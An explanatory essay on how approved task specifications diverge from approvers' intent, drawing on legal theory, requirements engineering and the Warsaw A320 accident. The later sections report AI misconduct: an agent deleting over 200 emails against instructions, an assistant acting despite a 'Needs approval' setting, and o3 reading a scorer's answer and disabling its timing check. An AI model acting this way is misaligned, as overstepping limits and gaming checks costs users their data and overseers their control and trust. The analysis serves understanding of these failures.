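# The gap between an approved task specification and what the approving human meant

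## What is approved, and what the approver meant

People increasingly give tasks to automated systems by agreeing to a text, such as a plan that a coding assistant has drafted, a list of conditions the finished work must meet, or a rule about which files a program may open. Once the person agrees, the system starts work and decides for itself which folders it needs to read, which messages to send, and what to delete. A task specification is a formal or structured description that states explicitly what a system is to achieve and within what limits. The approver is the person whose agreement lets the system act on the specification.

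A system can follow an approved specification exactly and still produce something the approver did not want. Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks that behaviour conforms to the specification, from validation, which checks that the specification is the one the person wanted. In an example from Lahiri (2026), *Intent Formalization*, someone asks a programming assistant to remove the duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The assistant might return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, dropping every number that occurs twice. Either reading yields a precise specification that a computer can check a program against. Lahiri regards validation as the bottleneck because only the user can say whether the specification is the right one.

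### From a request to an action

Delegation by text runs through four stages: a request, a specification based on it, permissions derived from the specification, and finally actions. Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to send last quarter's travel receipts to the accountant and tidy the folder. The assistant turns the request into two clauses, which the worker approves:

(a) The assistant emails every receipt dated July to September in /finance/travel to the accountant.

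(b) At the end, no two files in that folder are identical.

Before acting, the assistant derives three permissions from these clauses: to read /finance, to send mail with attachments, and to delete in /finance/travel. A derived permission is one that the system infers from the approved task or rule, for an action the approver never named.

Each stage adds something to the request. "Last quarter" has become July to September, which is right if the firm uses calendar quarters and the worker asks in the autumn. "Tidy" has become "free of duplicates", though the worker might have wanted the files renamed or sorted by trip. Read access covers all of /finance, perhaps because the accountant's address is in a contacts file one level above the receipts. None of these choices looks unreasonable, and an approver in a hurry would accept them all.

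But clause (b) is broken only if the folder contains two separate files with the same contents. An empty folder contains no files, so the clause holds. The assistant could email the receipts, delete everything in /finance/travel including the originals, and meet both clauses using permissions it already has. If clause (a) is read as covering only the receipts in the folder at the end, the assistant could skip the email too, because emptying the folder first would leave nothing to send.

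This problem also occurs in practice. Lahiri describes a specification that a language model wrote for a function that should return the elements two arrays have in common. It was written in Dafny, a programming language designed for machine-checked proofs, and required everything in the result to appear in both arrays and nothing to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automated test then showed that a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Changing an "if" to "if and only if" fixed this by also requiring every shared element to appear in the result. Clause (b) has the same flaw. Requirements engineers would say that it ensures a tidy folder only under the assumption that nobody in the world it applies to would tidy a folder by emptying it.

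The payslips raise a different problem. They are stored in /finance/payslips, so permission to read /finance covers them. Neither clause mentions them, so an assistant could open every payslip while looking for the receipts and still pass verification. The permission to send mail also doesn't name a recipient. An approver could study (a) and (b) carefully and find the hole in (b) but learn nothing about the payslips, because the problem arises only when the assistant works out what access it needs.

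### Where people approve such texts

Many programmers do this. In spec-driven development, a written specification comes before the code. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes an emerging version in which an agent (a language model that can use tools and take actions) writes a specification from a high-level prompt, people review and refine it, and the same agent or another one builds the software. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. Developers or their agents added 92% of the files in 2026.

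Agarwal and colleagues also interviewed 21 practitioners. Agents drafted the specifications, and the people supplied the intent and reviewed the result. But most of those who used the tools without having built one read the drafts only in part or passed the review to other agents. In the more active and popular repositories, bots had written 68.5% of the line-by-line comments on specifications, though people may discuss specifications in places GitHub does not record. Agarwal and colleagues point out a consequence for both verification and validation. When one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can run through all three, so the tests can pass even though nobody has compared the specification with what the person wanted.

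In student projects, *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) found 27 prompts asking an agent to write a specification. The median prompt was 120 words long, and the shortest was "you can write the spec". The students or their agents edited only 12% of the specifications after coding began. Student projects are weak evidence about professional teams, but they show how little of the approver's own wording an approved text may contain.

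Users of general assistants more often approve permissions than specifications. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Anthropic's chatbot Claude offered three settings for each kind of action: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude still created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the browser log did show the action marked as needing no approval. In effect, Claude treated the request as approval and skipped the question the user expected.

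*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that deployed coding agents combine automated review with permission rules that users can set once and reuse. By setting such a rule, the approver permits a whole class of actions before the task exists. Michael and Roesner observe that systems that apply a one-time decision to all later circumstances rely on an assumption that may not hold.

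What a user approves sometimes plainly differs from what the user meant. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests. One had given an agent access to an entire workspace while asking it to change a single project, and the agent changed other projects too. Another found that full permission sometimes led to extra files and a rewritten README. Neither agent had necessarily exceeded the access its user had granted. The users would say they had not meant to allow these changes, which raises the question of what exactly they would be claiming.

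### Four senses of "meant"

"What the approver meant" can refer to at least four things: the thought in the approver's mind at the moment of approval, the purpose behind the request, the expectations too obvious to state, and the verdict the approver would give if shown the action. In easy cases the four agree, which is why one word is enough in ordinary speech. But any two of them can differ, as the receipts example shows.

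| Senses that part | Case |
|---|---|
| Thought and purpose | The worker pictures the scans she made in August. The purpose, getting the quarter's travel costs to the accountant, also covers a taxi receipt that a colleague saved in the folder and that she has never seen. |
| Thought and expectation | She expects one copy of each receipt to survive the tidying. The idea never crosses her mind. |
| Thought and verdict | She pictures the assistant deleting the second copy of a hotel bill. If someone showed her that a colleague's spreadsheet links to that copy, she would refuse. |
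| Purpose and expectation | Opening her payslip to find her staff number would help the accountant match the receipts. She takes it for granted that the assistant will leave payslips alone. |
| Purpose and verdict | Faced with a list of fourteen files to delete, she takes fright and says no. All fourteen are exact copies, and clearing them out was the point. |
| Expectation and verdict | She expects the receipts to go only to the accountant she knows. On learning that the accountant is on leave and a stand-in is doing the books, she would agree to the new address. |

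What a user pictured is a poor guide to a task of any size, because people picture so little of the task. A loyal assistant that acted only on what its user had pictured would stop at the colleague's taxi receipt. One that acted on the user's purpose alone would have the opposite problem and go into the payslips.

In ordinary conversation, people rely on shared expectations and leave out qualifications that any reasonable person would supply. A passage on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy gives the example of someone who tells a group of friends that everyone is invited to a party. The speaker does not mean everyone in the world, and no listener thinks so. This habit is efficient between people who share a background, but it means that the most important limits on a task, such as not destroying the originals, are often the least likely to be written down.

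The verdict is the best basis for settling a dispute because it concerns the action itself. But collecting one for every action would defeat the point of delegating, and people sometimes give verdicts they would take back, as the worker does with her fourteen copies. A verdict can also come too late. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described an agent that did something different from what the practitioner had expected when approving the action.

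### Vehicles in the park

Lawyers have argued over a version of this problem since 1958, when the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart published an example about a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart concluded that general words have "a core of settled meaning", where nobody doubts that the rule applies, surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. He thought the core had to exist because, without standard instances on which everyone agrees, people could not use rules to tell each other what to do.

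Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, attacked the idea of a core. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, and other citizens who think it an eyesore appeal to the rule. A truck is a standard example of a vehicle, yet the rule hardly seems to be about memorials. Fuller argued that the car only seems to be excluded by the wording alone. A noisy car has to stay out whether the rule exists to keep the park quiet or to keep strollers safe, and people see this so quickly that they do not notice they have considered the rule's purpose.

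Fuller added a second case, in which a law's wording covers someone it was not meant to cover and misses someone it was. The law makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who fell asleep sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is not yet asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the second man and freed the passenger would have failed in fidelity to the law, and clearly thought not.

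Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Fuller found a real problem but explained it badly. The truck conflicts with the rule only because it is a vehicle. If the patriots had proposed a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought the rule applied. So the rule's words must have a meaning that people can understand apart from its purpose, or the purpose would have nothing to conflict with. Schauer prefers the example of the sleeping passenger, because the passenger is clearly asleep, while a truck on a pedestal has arguably stopped being a vehicle. An actual case, *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), shows the conflict even more clearly. The wording of New York's law on wills gave an inheritance to a grandson who had murdered his grandfather to get it.

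Schauer also distinguishes a rule's purpose, as a reasonable person would see it, from the thoughts of those who drafted it. Fuller favored purpose. The park example illustrates the other senses too. An ambulance answering an emergency is noisy and might hit a stroller, so it conflicts with both of Fuller's candidate purposes, yet no reasonable person would take the rule to keep it out. The townspeople in Fuller's story have been shown the truck and disagree about it. When several people are responsible for a text, there may be no single verdict they would give.

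The debate is still unsettled. A reviewer of Schauer's article, writing in the online journal Jotwell, reports that most legal theorists appear to side with Hart, but came away from the article persuaded that Fuller was right. The distinction between the bicycle and the truck is useful for approvals. It is unclear whether "vehicle" includes a bicycle, and a careful drafter or a well-placed question can fix that, but the word clearly includes the truck and the result is still wrong.

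Both defects in the receipts text are like the truck case, because the wording clearly covers something the approver didn't mean. An empty folder satisfies "No two files are identical", and the payslips are in /finance. An assistant that asked about every vague word in the request would ask about "tidy" and "last quarter" but still read the payslips. A hotel bill for a September trip that the hotel dated 1 October is like the case of the man with the blanket, because the purpose covers it but clause (a) leaves it out.

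People approve a text partly to limit what the system decides for itself, and an assistant that is free to interpret the text's purpose regains much of that discretion. People can also predict what someone else will do with a rule because the rule has what Hart called a core of settled meaning. These are reasons not to conclude too quickly that assistants should simply follow purpose, as Fuller would have judges do.

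### Whether there was a meaning to lose

All of this assumes that the approver meant something before the question came up, which psychologists have given reasons to doubt. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviewed research in which two ways of asking that should have been equivalent drew systematically different answers. In the best-known pattern, people choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but put a higher price on the unlikely large one. Slovic concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering instead of reporting ones they already have. If the ranking depends on the method, it is hard to say in what sense the preference existed beforehand. Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *The Construction of Preference*, add that time pressure, framing and reference points also affect people's choices.

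Applied to approvals, the objection is that the worker had no view about the older of two identical scans. She agrees to an offer to clear fourteen redundant copies but refuses a proposal to permanently delete fourteen financial records, even though the files are the same. The approved text therefore cannot have lost her meaning, because she had none. The objection applies most strongly to the verdict, which is her answer to a question and changes with the question's wording.

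The way people write specifications gives the objection some support. The practitioners Agarwal and colleagues studied kept developing their intent as they built. Some started with only a vague idea and made a prototype to find out what they wanted. One reads the agent's draft asking, "is that what I want?", which suggests that they don't already know.

The best reply concedes that the approver has no prior view on many details, and that a search for what she really meant by them will find nothing. But it does not follow that she has no prior view on anything. Preference reversals arise when the options are close enough for the method of asking to change the choice, and it is hard to imagine an honest description of losing every original receipt that would make the worker welcome it. A practitioner who reads a draft and sees that it is wrong must be comparing it with something, even something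 the practitioner cannot yet put into words. An approver's meaning therefore seems to be firm on some points and absent on others.

Where it is absent, an assistant that picks an option has made its own decision, and the approver's earlier agreement to the text does not make that decision hers. If people construct their answers on the spot, as the objection holds, then approvals are less reliable, because an approver's answer to a sentence about identical files is weak evidence of how she would answer if shown a list of files to delete. The definition of the verdict must then also include a standard way of asking, which gives the approver an accurate description of the action and its effects and enough time to take it in.

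### The argument from the text to the action

When something goes wrong, the designer of such a system can argue that the user approved the specification and the specification allowed it. This defence has three premises.

P1. The approver approved specification S with understanding.

P2. S permits action a.

P3. Whoever approves S with understanding approves whatever S permits.

Conclusion. The approver approved a.

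The argument is valid, so anyone who denies that the worker approved the emptying of her folder must reject at least one premise. Each premise contains a phrase whose meaning can shift.

"With understanding", in P1, might mean that the worker understood what the sentences say, or that she knew what would follow from them. In the first sense, P1 is often true but P3 is doubtful, because someone can understand clause (b) and never think of an empty folder. In the second, P3 looks close to a truism, but P1 is hardly ever true. The defence works only if a single level of understanding is common enough to make P1 true and deep enough to make P3 true.

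"Permits" in P2 is similarly loose. Clauses (a) and (b) permit reading the payslips only in the sense that they do not forbid it, and in that sense they permit everything else they do not forbid. The assistant can open the payslips because of the derived permission to read /finance. If S means the two clauses alone, P2 fails for the payslips in any relevant sense of "permits". If S includes the derived permissions, P2 holds, but P1 then requires the worker to have understood those permissions too, and she may never have seen them.

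P3, the philosophical premise, conflicts with what philosophers call the opacity of consent: agreeing to something under one description does not amount to agreeing to it under every other true description. But there are good practical reasons to accept P3. People hold each other to contracts even when neither side foresaw every consequence, and contracts would be of little use otherwise. If an approval covered only what the approver had thought of, it would cover almost nothing, since the worker did not picture the format of the email, the order of the attachments or any of the file names.

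## What a specification leaves out

The worker approved two clauses about her receipts without thinking about the format of the email or the possibility of an empty folder. Omitting the format does no harm, but she could lose the originals because the clauses don't cover an empty folder. To tell harmful omissions from harmless ones, we need an account of what a specification has to contain. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed one in the 1990s in requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system is for.

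### The world and the machine

In "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), Jackson and Zave define a requirement as a condition that somebody wants to be true in the world. People can usually state it without mentioning a computer. A specification describes what the computer should do at the only points where it touches the world, which are few, such as the sensors it reads and the switches it sets. Zave later summed up the framework's lesson by calling the environment "the only thing" that matters to requirements.

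Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, work through the example of a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, but the computer that controls the turnstile has no way to detect an entry. It can detect a coin in the slot and a push on the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. Two facts about the turnstile make up for this. Each entry needs its own push, and nobody can push a locked barrier. So the computer only has to lock the barrier whenever another push would put pushes ahead of coins:

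entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

Turnstiles allow at most one entry per push, and the computer ensures that pushes never exceed coins. Together, these keep entries from exceeding coins, which is what the zoo wants. If a teenager vaults over the barrier, there is an entry without a push, and the zoo loses a fare even though the computer worked correctly.

The general form is short:

W, S ⊢ R

Here W stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement, and ⊢ means that R follows from W and S. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses E, for environment, instead of W, and adds the condition that R must follow without further knowledge of the world. If a reader has to supply an unstated fact to derive R, that fact is missing from W.

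### Three ways to lose the receipts

In the receipts example, R might be that the accountant has every travel receipt from last quarter and one copy of each remains in the folder. S is clauses (a) and (b). W includes the beliefs that all the quarter's receipts are in /finance/travel, that the firm's quarter runs from July to September, and that the contacts file has the accountant's current address.

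S can be wrong even when all of W is true. An assistant that emails the receipts and then empties the folder has met both clauses of S, and the facts in W about quarters and addresses don't rule this out. The assumption that nobody tidies a folder by emptying it can't go in W, because Jackson reserves W for what is true of the world regardless of the machine, and this assumption is about what the machine will do. The worker could safely rely on it if she gave the job to a colleague, who would be part of her world, but when she gives the job to software, it has to become a clause of S, such as "one copy of every file remains".

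W can also be false when S has no faults. Suppose a colleague keeps four train tickets in his inbox and never saves them to the folder. The assistant sends everything in the folder for the quarter, and the accountant is still four tickets short. Rewording (a) would help only if it also gave the assistant access to the colleague's mail. The firm could instead tell its staff to save their tickets, which would make W true. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, recommends this kind of measure for assumptions about what people will do, because the machine cannot enforce those assumptions.

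Van Lamsweerde's example is a car that releases its handbrake automatically when the driver wants to drive off. The controller cannot detect what the driver wants, so it uses rising engine speed as the signal. Engine speed also rises when the air conditioner comes on, so the handbrake can release when the driver doesn't want to move.

The payslip problem comes from R. Even if someone repairs clause (b) and checks every belief in W, the assistant could still open every payslip while getting the receipts to the accountant and leaving the folder in order. R as written follows from W and S, but the worker also wanted the payslips left alone and never put that into R, so even a flawless proof would not show that she got everything she wanted. An engineer can find a weak clause by looking for ways around it and can check a doubtful assumption against the facts, but neither method reveals a requirement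 that nobody thought to mention.

### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw, hit an embankment and caught fire. One of the two pilots and one of the 64 passengers died.

An airliner slows down after landing partly with ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, and partly with thrust reversers, which turn the engines' thrust forwards. Reverse thrust in flight is catastrophic, so the A320's designers locked these devices until the aircraft was on the ground. They needed signals that could stand in for being on the ground, and the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) lists the ones they chose. The reversers would deploy only once the shock absorbers on both main landing-gear legs were compressed, which took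 a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The spoilers would extend on the same condition, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots.

In terms of the formula:

- R: the crew can use the spoilers and reversers when the aircraft is on the runway, and cannot use them in the air.
- S: the system unlocks each device when, and only when, its signals are present.
- W: the signals are present when, and only when, the aircraft is on the runway.

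The tower had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change of wind, so they approached about 20 knots fast. They leaned the aircraft to the right against a crosswind, and the right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The recorders first registered the left leg as down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. During those nine seconds the crew set the reversers to full, but the reversers did not respond and the crew could not override the lock. Wheel speed did not release the spoilers either. The commission thought the tyres were aquaplaning, probably from the beginning, and a tyre riding on water may turn more slowly than the aircraft is moving. The spoilers were fully out within two seconds of the left leg compressing.

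So half of W was true. The designers most feared that the signals would appear in the air, which did not happen, but the signals also failed to appear on the ground. *5 Criteria for Credibility*, a set of slides on software safety arguments, reduces the assumption to "onGround ⇔ wheelRotating" and lists Warsaw as an example of a bad surrogate. An argument from such an assumption can be logical and still not match reality.

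The official account of this accident is more complicated than the simple version that makes it a popular textbook example. According to O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, an extract from a software engineering textbook, the inquiry showed that the braking software had worked to its specification and contained no errors. The Main Commission, however, named the crew's incorrect decisions and actions as the cause, and listed the design of the aircraft and gaps in its manual as factors that had affected those actions. The crew had not reacted to a tailwind well above the permitted 10 knots, and they carried on when they could still have climbed away for another attempt. The report is also inconsistent about whether the wheel brakes depended on the 72-knot condition.

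The report's figures allow a rough estimate of the lock's effect. At the average deceleration the aircraft later achieved, about 2.1 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 1,820 metres to stop from its speed at first contact, and it had 2,030 metres left. Earlier braking might therefore have been enough, but the few seconds the devices take to deploy could have used up the margin of about 210 metres. The commission put more weight on the excess speed, which lengthened the ground run by around 40%. Warsaw is a sound example of a false W, although the excess speed also contributed to the accident.

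In a discussion archived at the University of Bielefeld, a contributor named Mellor observed that engineers could have changed the software, or changed the landing gear so that a lighter load closed the switch. The software repair would alter S, while the landing gear repair would make W true by changing the world.

### Sentences with two readings

The formula assumes that everyone reads S the same way. Daniel Berry and Erik Kamsties, who studied the language of requirements documents, described a kind of ambiguity that does harm because nobody notices it. Two colleagues read the same sentence, and each immediately settles on a different meaning without noticing that there is another. Both then approve the text without asking about it. A word like "tidy" is less dangerous in this respect because readers can see that it is vague.

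In *The Syntactically Dangerous All and Plural in Specifications* (2005), Berry and Kamsties warned about sentences that give a property to a whole group. "All receipts have a cover sheet" could mean a sheet for each receipt or a single sheet for the bundle. They also warned about "only", which English speakers tend to put before the verb no matter which word it limits. Take the rule "The assistant may only email receipts to the accountant." It has at least three readings:

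- The assistant may do nothing with receipts except email them to the accountant.
- The assistant may email the accountant nothing except receipts.
- The assistant may email receipts to nobody except the accountant.

A worker thinking about confidentiality will read the instruction as a limit on who gets the receipts, but an assistant that reads it as a limit on what the accountant gets could send the receipts to anyone without violating it.

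Rereading the text may not help. Jackson points out that when a document leaves its terms unexplained, readers infer their meanings from the document itself. If a statement then seems false, they reinterpret its words instead of challenging it. Suppose the worker deliberately keeps two identical copies of a signed form. When she reads that no two files may be identical, she may decide that "identical" must refer only to accidental copies, and approve the specification.

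Jackson's remedy is to give each basic term a rule for recognising what it refers to. Even "mother" needs one, because "X is the mother of Y" doesn't make clear whether adoptive mothers and stepmothers count. "Natural mother" leaves the same doubt about surrogates, so Jackson chooses "genetic mother" and admits that technology might one day make that term unclear too. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows what can happen without such a rule. A control-panel light indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the light showed whether current was reaching the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson thinks the mistake was easy to make because nobody had written down what "shut" referred to.

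### What nobody writes down

Some of what is missing from R is tacit knowledge, which people rely on without putting it into words, sometimes because they have never had to. A programmer who hears that nobody may enter the zoo without paying could build a turnstile that takes one coin and admits one visitor before it accepts another coin. This turnstile satisfies the inequality, but it would frustrate a teacher who wants to pay for a whole class and then send the children through. Jackson and Zave mention school groups for this reason.

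*Beyond Spec Conformance* (Klimis, 2026) gives the example of a company whose style guide fixes the format of every error message. The specification for one payment function requires only error code 400 when a customer's balance is too low. A programmer returns that code with a message of their own, and all the tests pass. Another team's program then fails because it was built for the standard format. Klimis also built a mock service that fully met its specification, and found that it delivered 42% of what its stakeholders expected, weighted by their confidence. This shows that software can meet its specification and still fall far short of expectations, but the 42% figure can't be applied to real software, because Klimis designed the service to break conventions and an author played all three stakeholders.

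Practitioners often report this problem. Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues published a round of the international survey series Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering (NaPiRE) in 2017. Respondents from 228 companies in ten countries picked their five worst problems from a list of 21. 48% chose incomplete or hidden requirements, the most common answer, and 41% chose poor communication with the customer, which came second. The responses are people's impressions of their own projects, collected before language models drafted specifications, and they leave out any requirements that were still hidden from respondents at the time.

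The customer tends to have the knowledge needed to fill these gaps. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a review of published research, finds that validating requirements depends heavily on knowing the field. In the receipts example, the worker knows her colleagues' habits and which files are sensitive, but the assistant drafts the specification.

### The intent gap and three others

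Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". The problem is old, but AI systems now write code faster than people can review it, and the code looks right even when it isn't. Lahiri proposes intent formalization, in which software translates the user's informal request into statements that a computer can check. These range from a single worked example to a complete description in a specialised language.

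Since only the user can judge whether those statements are right, Lahiri wants automatic measures that catch bad ones early. Two of them use a set of worked examples, each pairing an input with its correct output. A specification is sound if it accepts every example, and complete to the extent that it rejects the same inputs paired with wrong outputs. By these measures, the specification that let a function always return an empty list was sound but incomplete. In the same evaluation, the measures revealed three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones, all of which human labellers had missed.

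But for a new task, the user still has to supply the correct outputs, although people may find an example easier to judge than a formula. Lahiri's examples also involve hardly any W, since a function that compares two lists depends only on the lists. The receipts assistant, however, depends on colleagues, calendars and a contacts file.

Sion and April (2026) reintroduce W in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, where they ask when a person should release software that an agent has both written and tested. They start from Jackson and Zave's formula. For the result to be right, W and S must entail R, and the program must satisfy S. Since nobody can test every input, a limited set of tests stands in for S. The result can therefore go wrong in four places.

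| Gap | Between | In the receipts example | Sion and April's treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | R and S | Clause (b) allows an empty folder, and neither clause protects the payslips. | A person approves a list of what the verifier's evidence must show before release. |
| Conformance | S and the program | The assistant skips the September receipts. | An independent verifier checks the program. |
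| Evaluation | The tests the builder can see and S | The assistant handles the ten sample files and fails on others. | The verifier keeps its own tests from the builder. |
| Model | W and the world in actual use | The colleague's train tickets are in his inbox. | Evidence from use leads to revisions. |

Human approval is meant to address the requirement gap. Sion and April claim only that their process exposes the gap, not that approval closes it. The person approves a "Verification Contract", which lists specific guarantees, the evidence each one needs, and any questions the specification leaves unanswered. In their example, users may read only the documents they own, and the contract lists whether an administrator may read everything as an open question. Without that entry, the agent would probably have decided this itself.

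But an open question gets into the contract only if somebody notices it. The receipts clauses contain no ambiguity about payslips, so a careful verifier could read them and have nothing to ask. The approver has to compare a written S with an R that exists mostly in her head. She may well spot a wrong line, but to spot a missing one she would have to think of it herself, and if she had, she would probably have put it in the request. Approval can therefore narrow the requirement gap when the text contains an error or an open question, but it does much less when the text omits something.

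In Sion and April's experiment on three services with 46 planted faults, a verifier working in a fresh context caught more of the faults than the builder's own tests did, and it also exposed ambiguities in the specification. A verifier from a different AI company did not catch more. But the verifiers received S directly and the experiment produced no contracts, so it provides no evidence about what a human approver would have noticed.

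Leaving the system to learn W from experience is also risky when it can delete files, because the evidence may arrive after the damage. The worker could have corrected some of the assistant's beliefs in seconds if she had seen them, but the text she approved contained only S.

### Whether more detail would help

Writing a better specification works once somebody has noticed a hole in the current one. A few more words in clause (b) would rule out the empty folder, and a third clause could put the payslips off limits.

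It is hard to say when a specification would be complete. Jackson contrasts a keyboard, which engineers built so that nobody can doubt whether someone hit a key, with a traffic accident, where people may well doubt whether one car hit another. Most of the world is like the accident, and any general statement about it may have an unlimited number of exceptions. A clause such as "one copy of every file remains" doesn't settle whether a photograph and a scan of the same receipt count as copies, or what to do with a file that the firm has a legal duty to destroy. Each answer adds a sentence, which may itself contain an "all" or an "only" that needs exceptions.

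Clauses also affect one another, and the number of pairs to check for conflicts grows from one with two clauses to 190 with twenty. People who already read only part of their agents' drafts are unlikely to read a longer one more carefully. A formal language would remove the problem with "only", but fewer approvers can read one, and how well they understand it would need to be tested.

There are ways to keep the text short. Sion and April argue that their contract grows with the number of requirements and risks, not with the size of the program. That helps with a large program, but for a small errand with access to all of /finance, the list of risks would be most of the contract. Lahiri proposes directing the user's attention to where it is most likely to matter, the points on which different AI systems would write different programs from the same request. This would catch the two meanings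 of "remove duplicates". It would miss the payslips if every program searched /finance from the top down, because they would all agree and nobody would think to ask the worker.

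## Systems that meet the wording and defeat the purpose

A loophole in a specification does no harm until a system uses it. Given the clause "no two files in that folder are identical", most assistants would compare the files and delete the extra copies, and the worker would never learn that an empty folder would also satisfy the clause. How much she should worry about the loophole depends on how the assistant chooses among the ways to satisfy the clause.

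Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the specification as written but defeats its purpose. In Jackson and Zave's terms, S holds and R fails. Motive is not part of the definition, so an assistant that empties the folder games clause (b) whether it worked out the loophole or found it by accident. The braking lock at Warsaw also fits the definition, but people usually reserve the term for systems that select one behaviour from many, and the lock had only one. AI researchers often call specification gaming "reward hacking" or "cheating", but they also use both terms for other misconduct, which makes published rates hard to compare.

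Three other kinds of trouble look similar from the outside.

| | Does it meet the specification? | Does it serve the purpose? | In the receipts example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Yes | No | The assistant emails the receipts and then empties the folder. |
| Disobedience | No, though it could have | Perhaps | The worker adds "delete nothing without asking me", and the assistant deletes fourteen files without asking. |
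| Failure | No, because it could not | No | The mail server rejects the September receipts as too large, and the assistant finds no other way to send them. |
| Faithful service to a bad request | Yes | Yes | The worker wants false dates on three receipts so that she can claim for them, and the assistant supplies them. |

Rewriting the text is the obvious remedy for gaming, but it doesn't help when an assistant ignores the text. When the worker falsifies her receipts, the fault is in what she wanted, not in the text or the assistant.

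### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an AI agent, OpenClaw, to her main email inbox. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). It had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but on the real one it deleted more than 200 emails. Screenshots on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026) show Yue asking what was going on while the agent ran deletion commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its own list of things to keep. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

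The agent violated the instruction "don't action until I tell you to" on any reading when it made 200 deletions that Yue never ordered. Because it broke the wording itself, this is not a case of specification gaming.

It is less clear whether the agent disobeyed or merely failed. According to Dataconomy, the larger inbox set off a technical process that removed Yue's safety constraints. If so, the agent was working from text that no longer contained the condition. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent later wrote to Yue, "I violated it", but it might well have written that in either case. Under both explanations, a lock on the delete command would have saved the emails, but a clearer instruction would not have.

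### The best of 200

An approver who reads clause (b) pictures a typical way of meeting it, in effect a behaviour drawn at random from all those that satisfy S. A small calculation shows how much the result can differ when a system looks for the highest-scoring behaviour instead.

Suppose that 1% of the behaviours that satisfy S are unwanted. One random draw is then unwanted 1% of the time. Now let the system draw 200 behaviours and carry out the one with the highest score, and suppose that every unwanted behaviour outscores every wanted one. The system will pick an unwanted behaviour whenever its 200 draws include at least one:

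1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

So an approver can correctly judge 99% of the ways to meet her specification and still get something unwanted 87% of the time. The chance reaches 50% after only 69 draws.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about scores. Unwanted behaviours can score higher because good behaviour often takes extra effort that the score doesn't reward. If the assistant prefers the quickest way to satisfy the clauses, it will choose a single command that deletes all the files over comparing every pair. But if the scores were unrelated to what the worker wanted, the best of 200 would be unwanted 1% of the time, just like a random draw. If wanted behaviours always scored higher, choosing the best of 200 would be safer for her than a random draw. If half of the unwanted behaviours outscored everything else and the other half scored like ordinary ones, the best of 200 would be unwanted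 about 63% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the draws are independent, but two hundred near-copies of one plan amount to a single draw. Real systems also build on attempts that scored well instead of drawing blindly. This may lead them to a loophole sooner, or it may keep them close to the decent solution they started from.

Tightening the text helps, but a wider search can undo the gain. If the worker cuts the unwanted share from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one unwanted result in 200 draws falls to 18%. With 2,000 draws, it rises back to 86%.

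### From a boat race to rigged tests

The early cases come from simple systems that hit on high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, retells some from a collection that Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020. The designers of one agent wanted it to win a virtual boat race but rewarded it for points, so the boat sped in circles collecting power-ups and never finished the course. Another team wanted a simulated claw to grab a ball and had a human observer judge its success. The claw hovered in front of the ball so that it appeared to be holding it.

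Unlike the boat agent, newer systems have general knowledge of what a race is, which is why METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) attracted attention. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 tasks in software and AI research. One task was to write a fast program for a numerical calculation. o3 wrote a program that found the answer the scoring software had already calculated, disabled the step that would have let the scorer measure the real running time, and returned that answer.

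METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a second set, where o3 could see the whole scoring program, and every run on one of those tasks eventually included it. These figures may miss some cases because people reviewed only the runs that METR's filters had flagged. Human testers had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knew of only one who had done anything similar. However, people also had cruder ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

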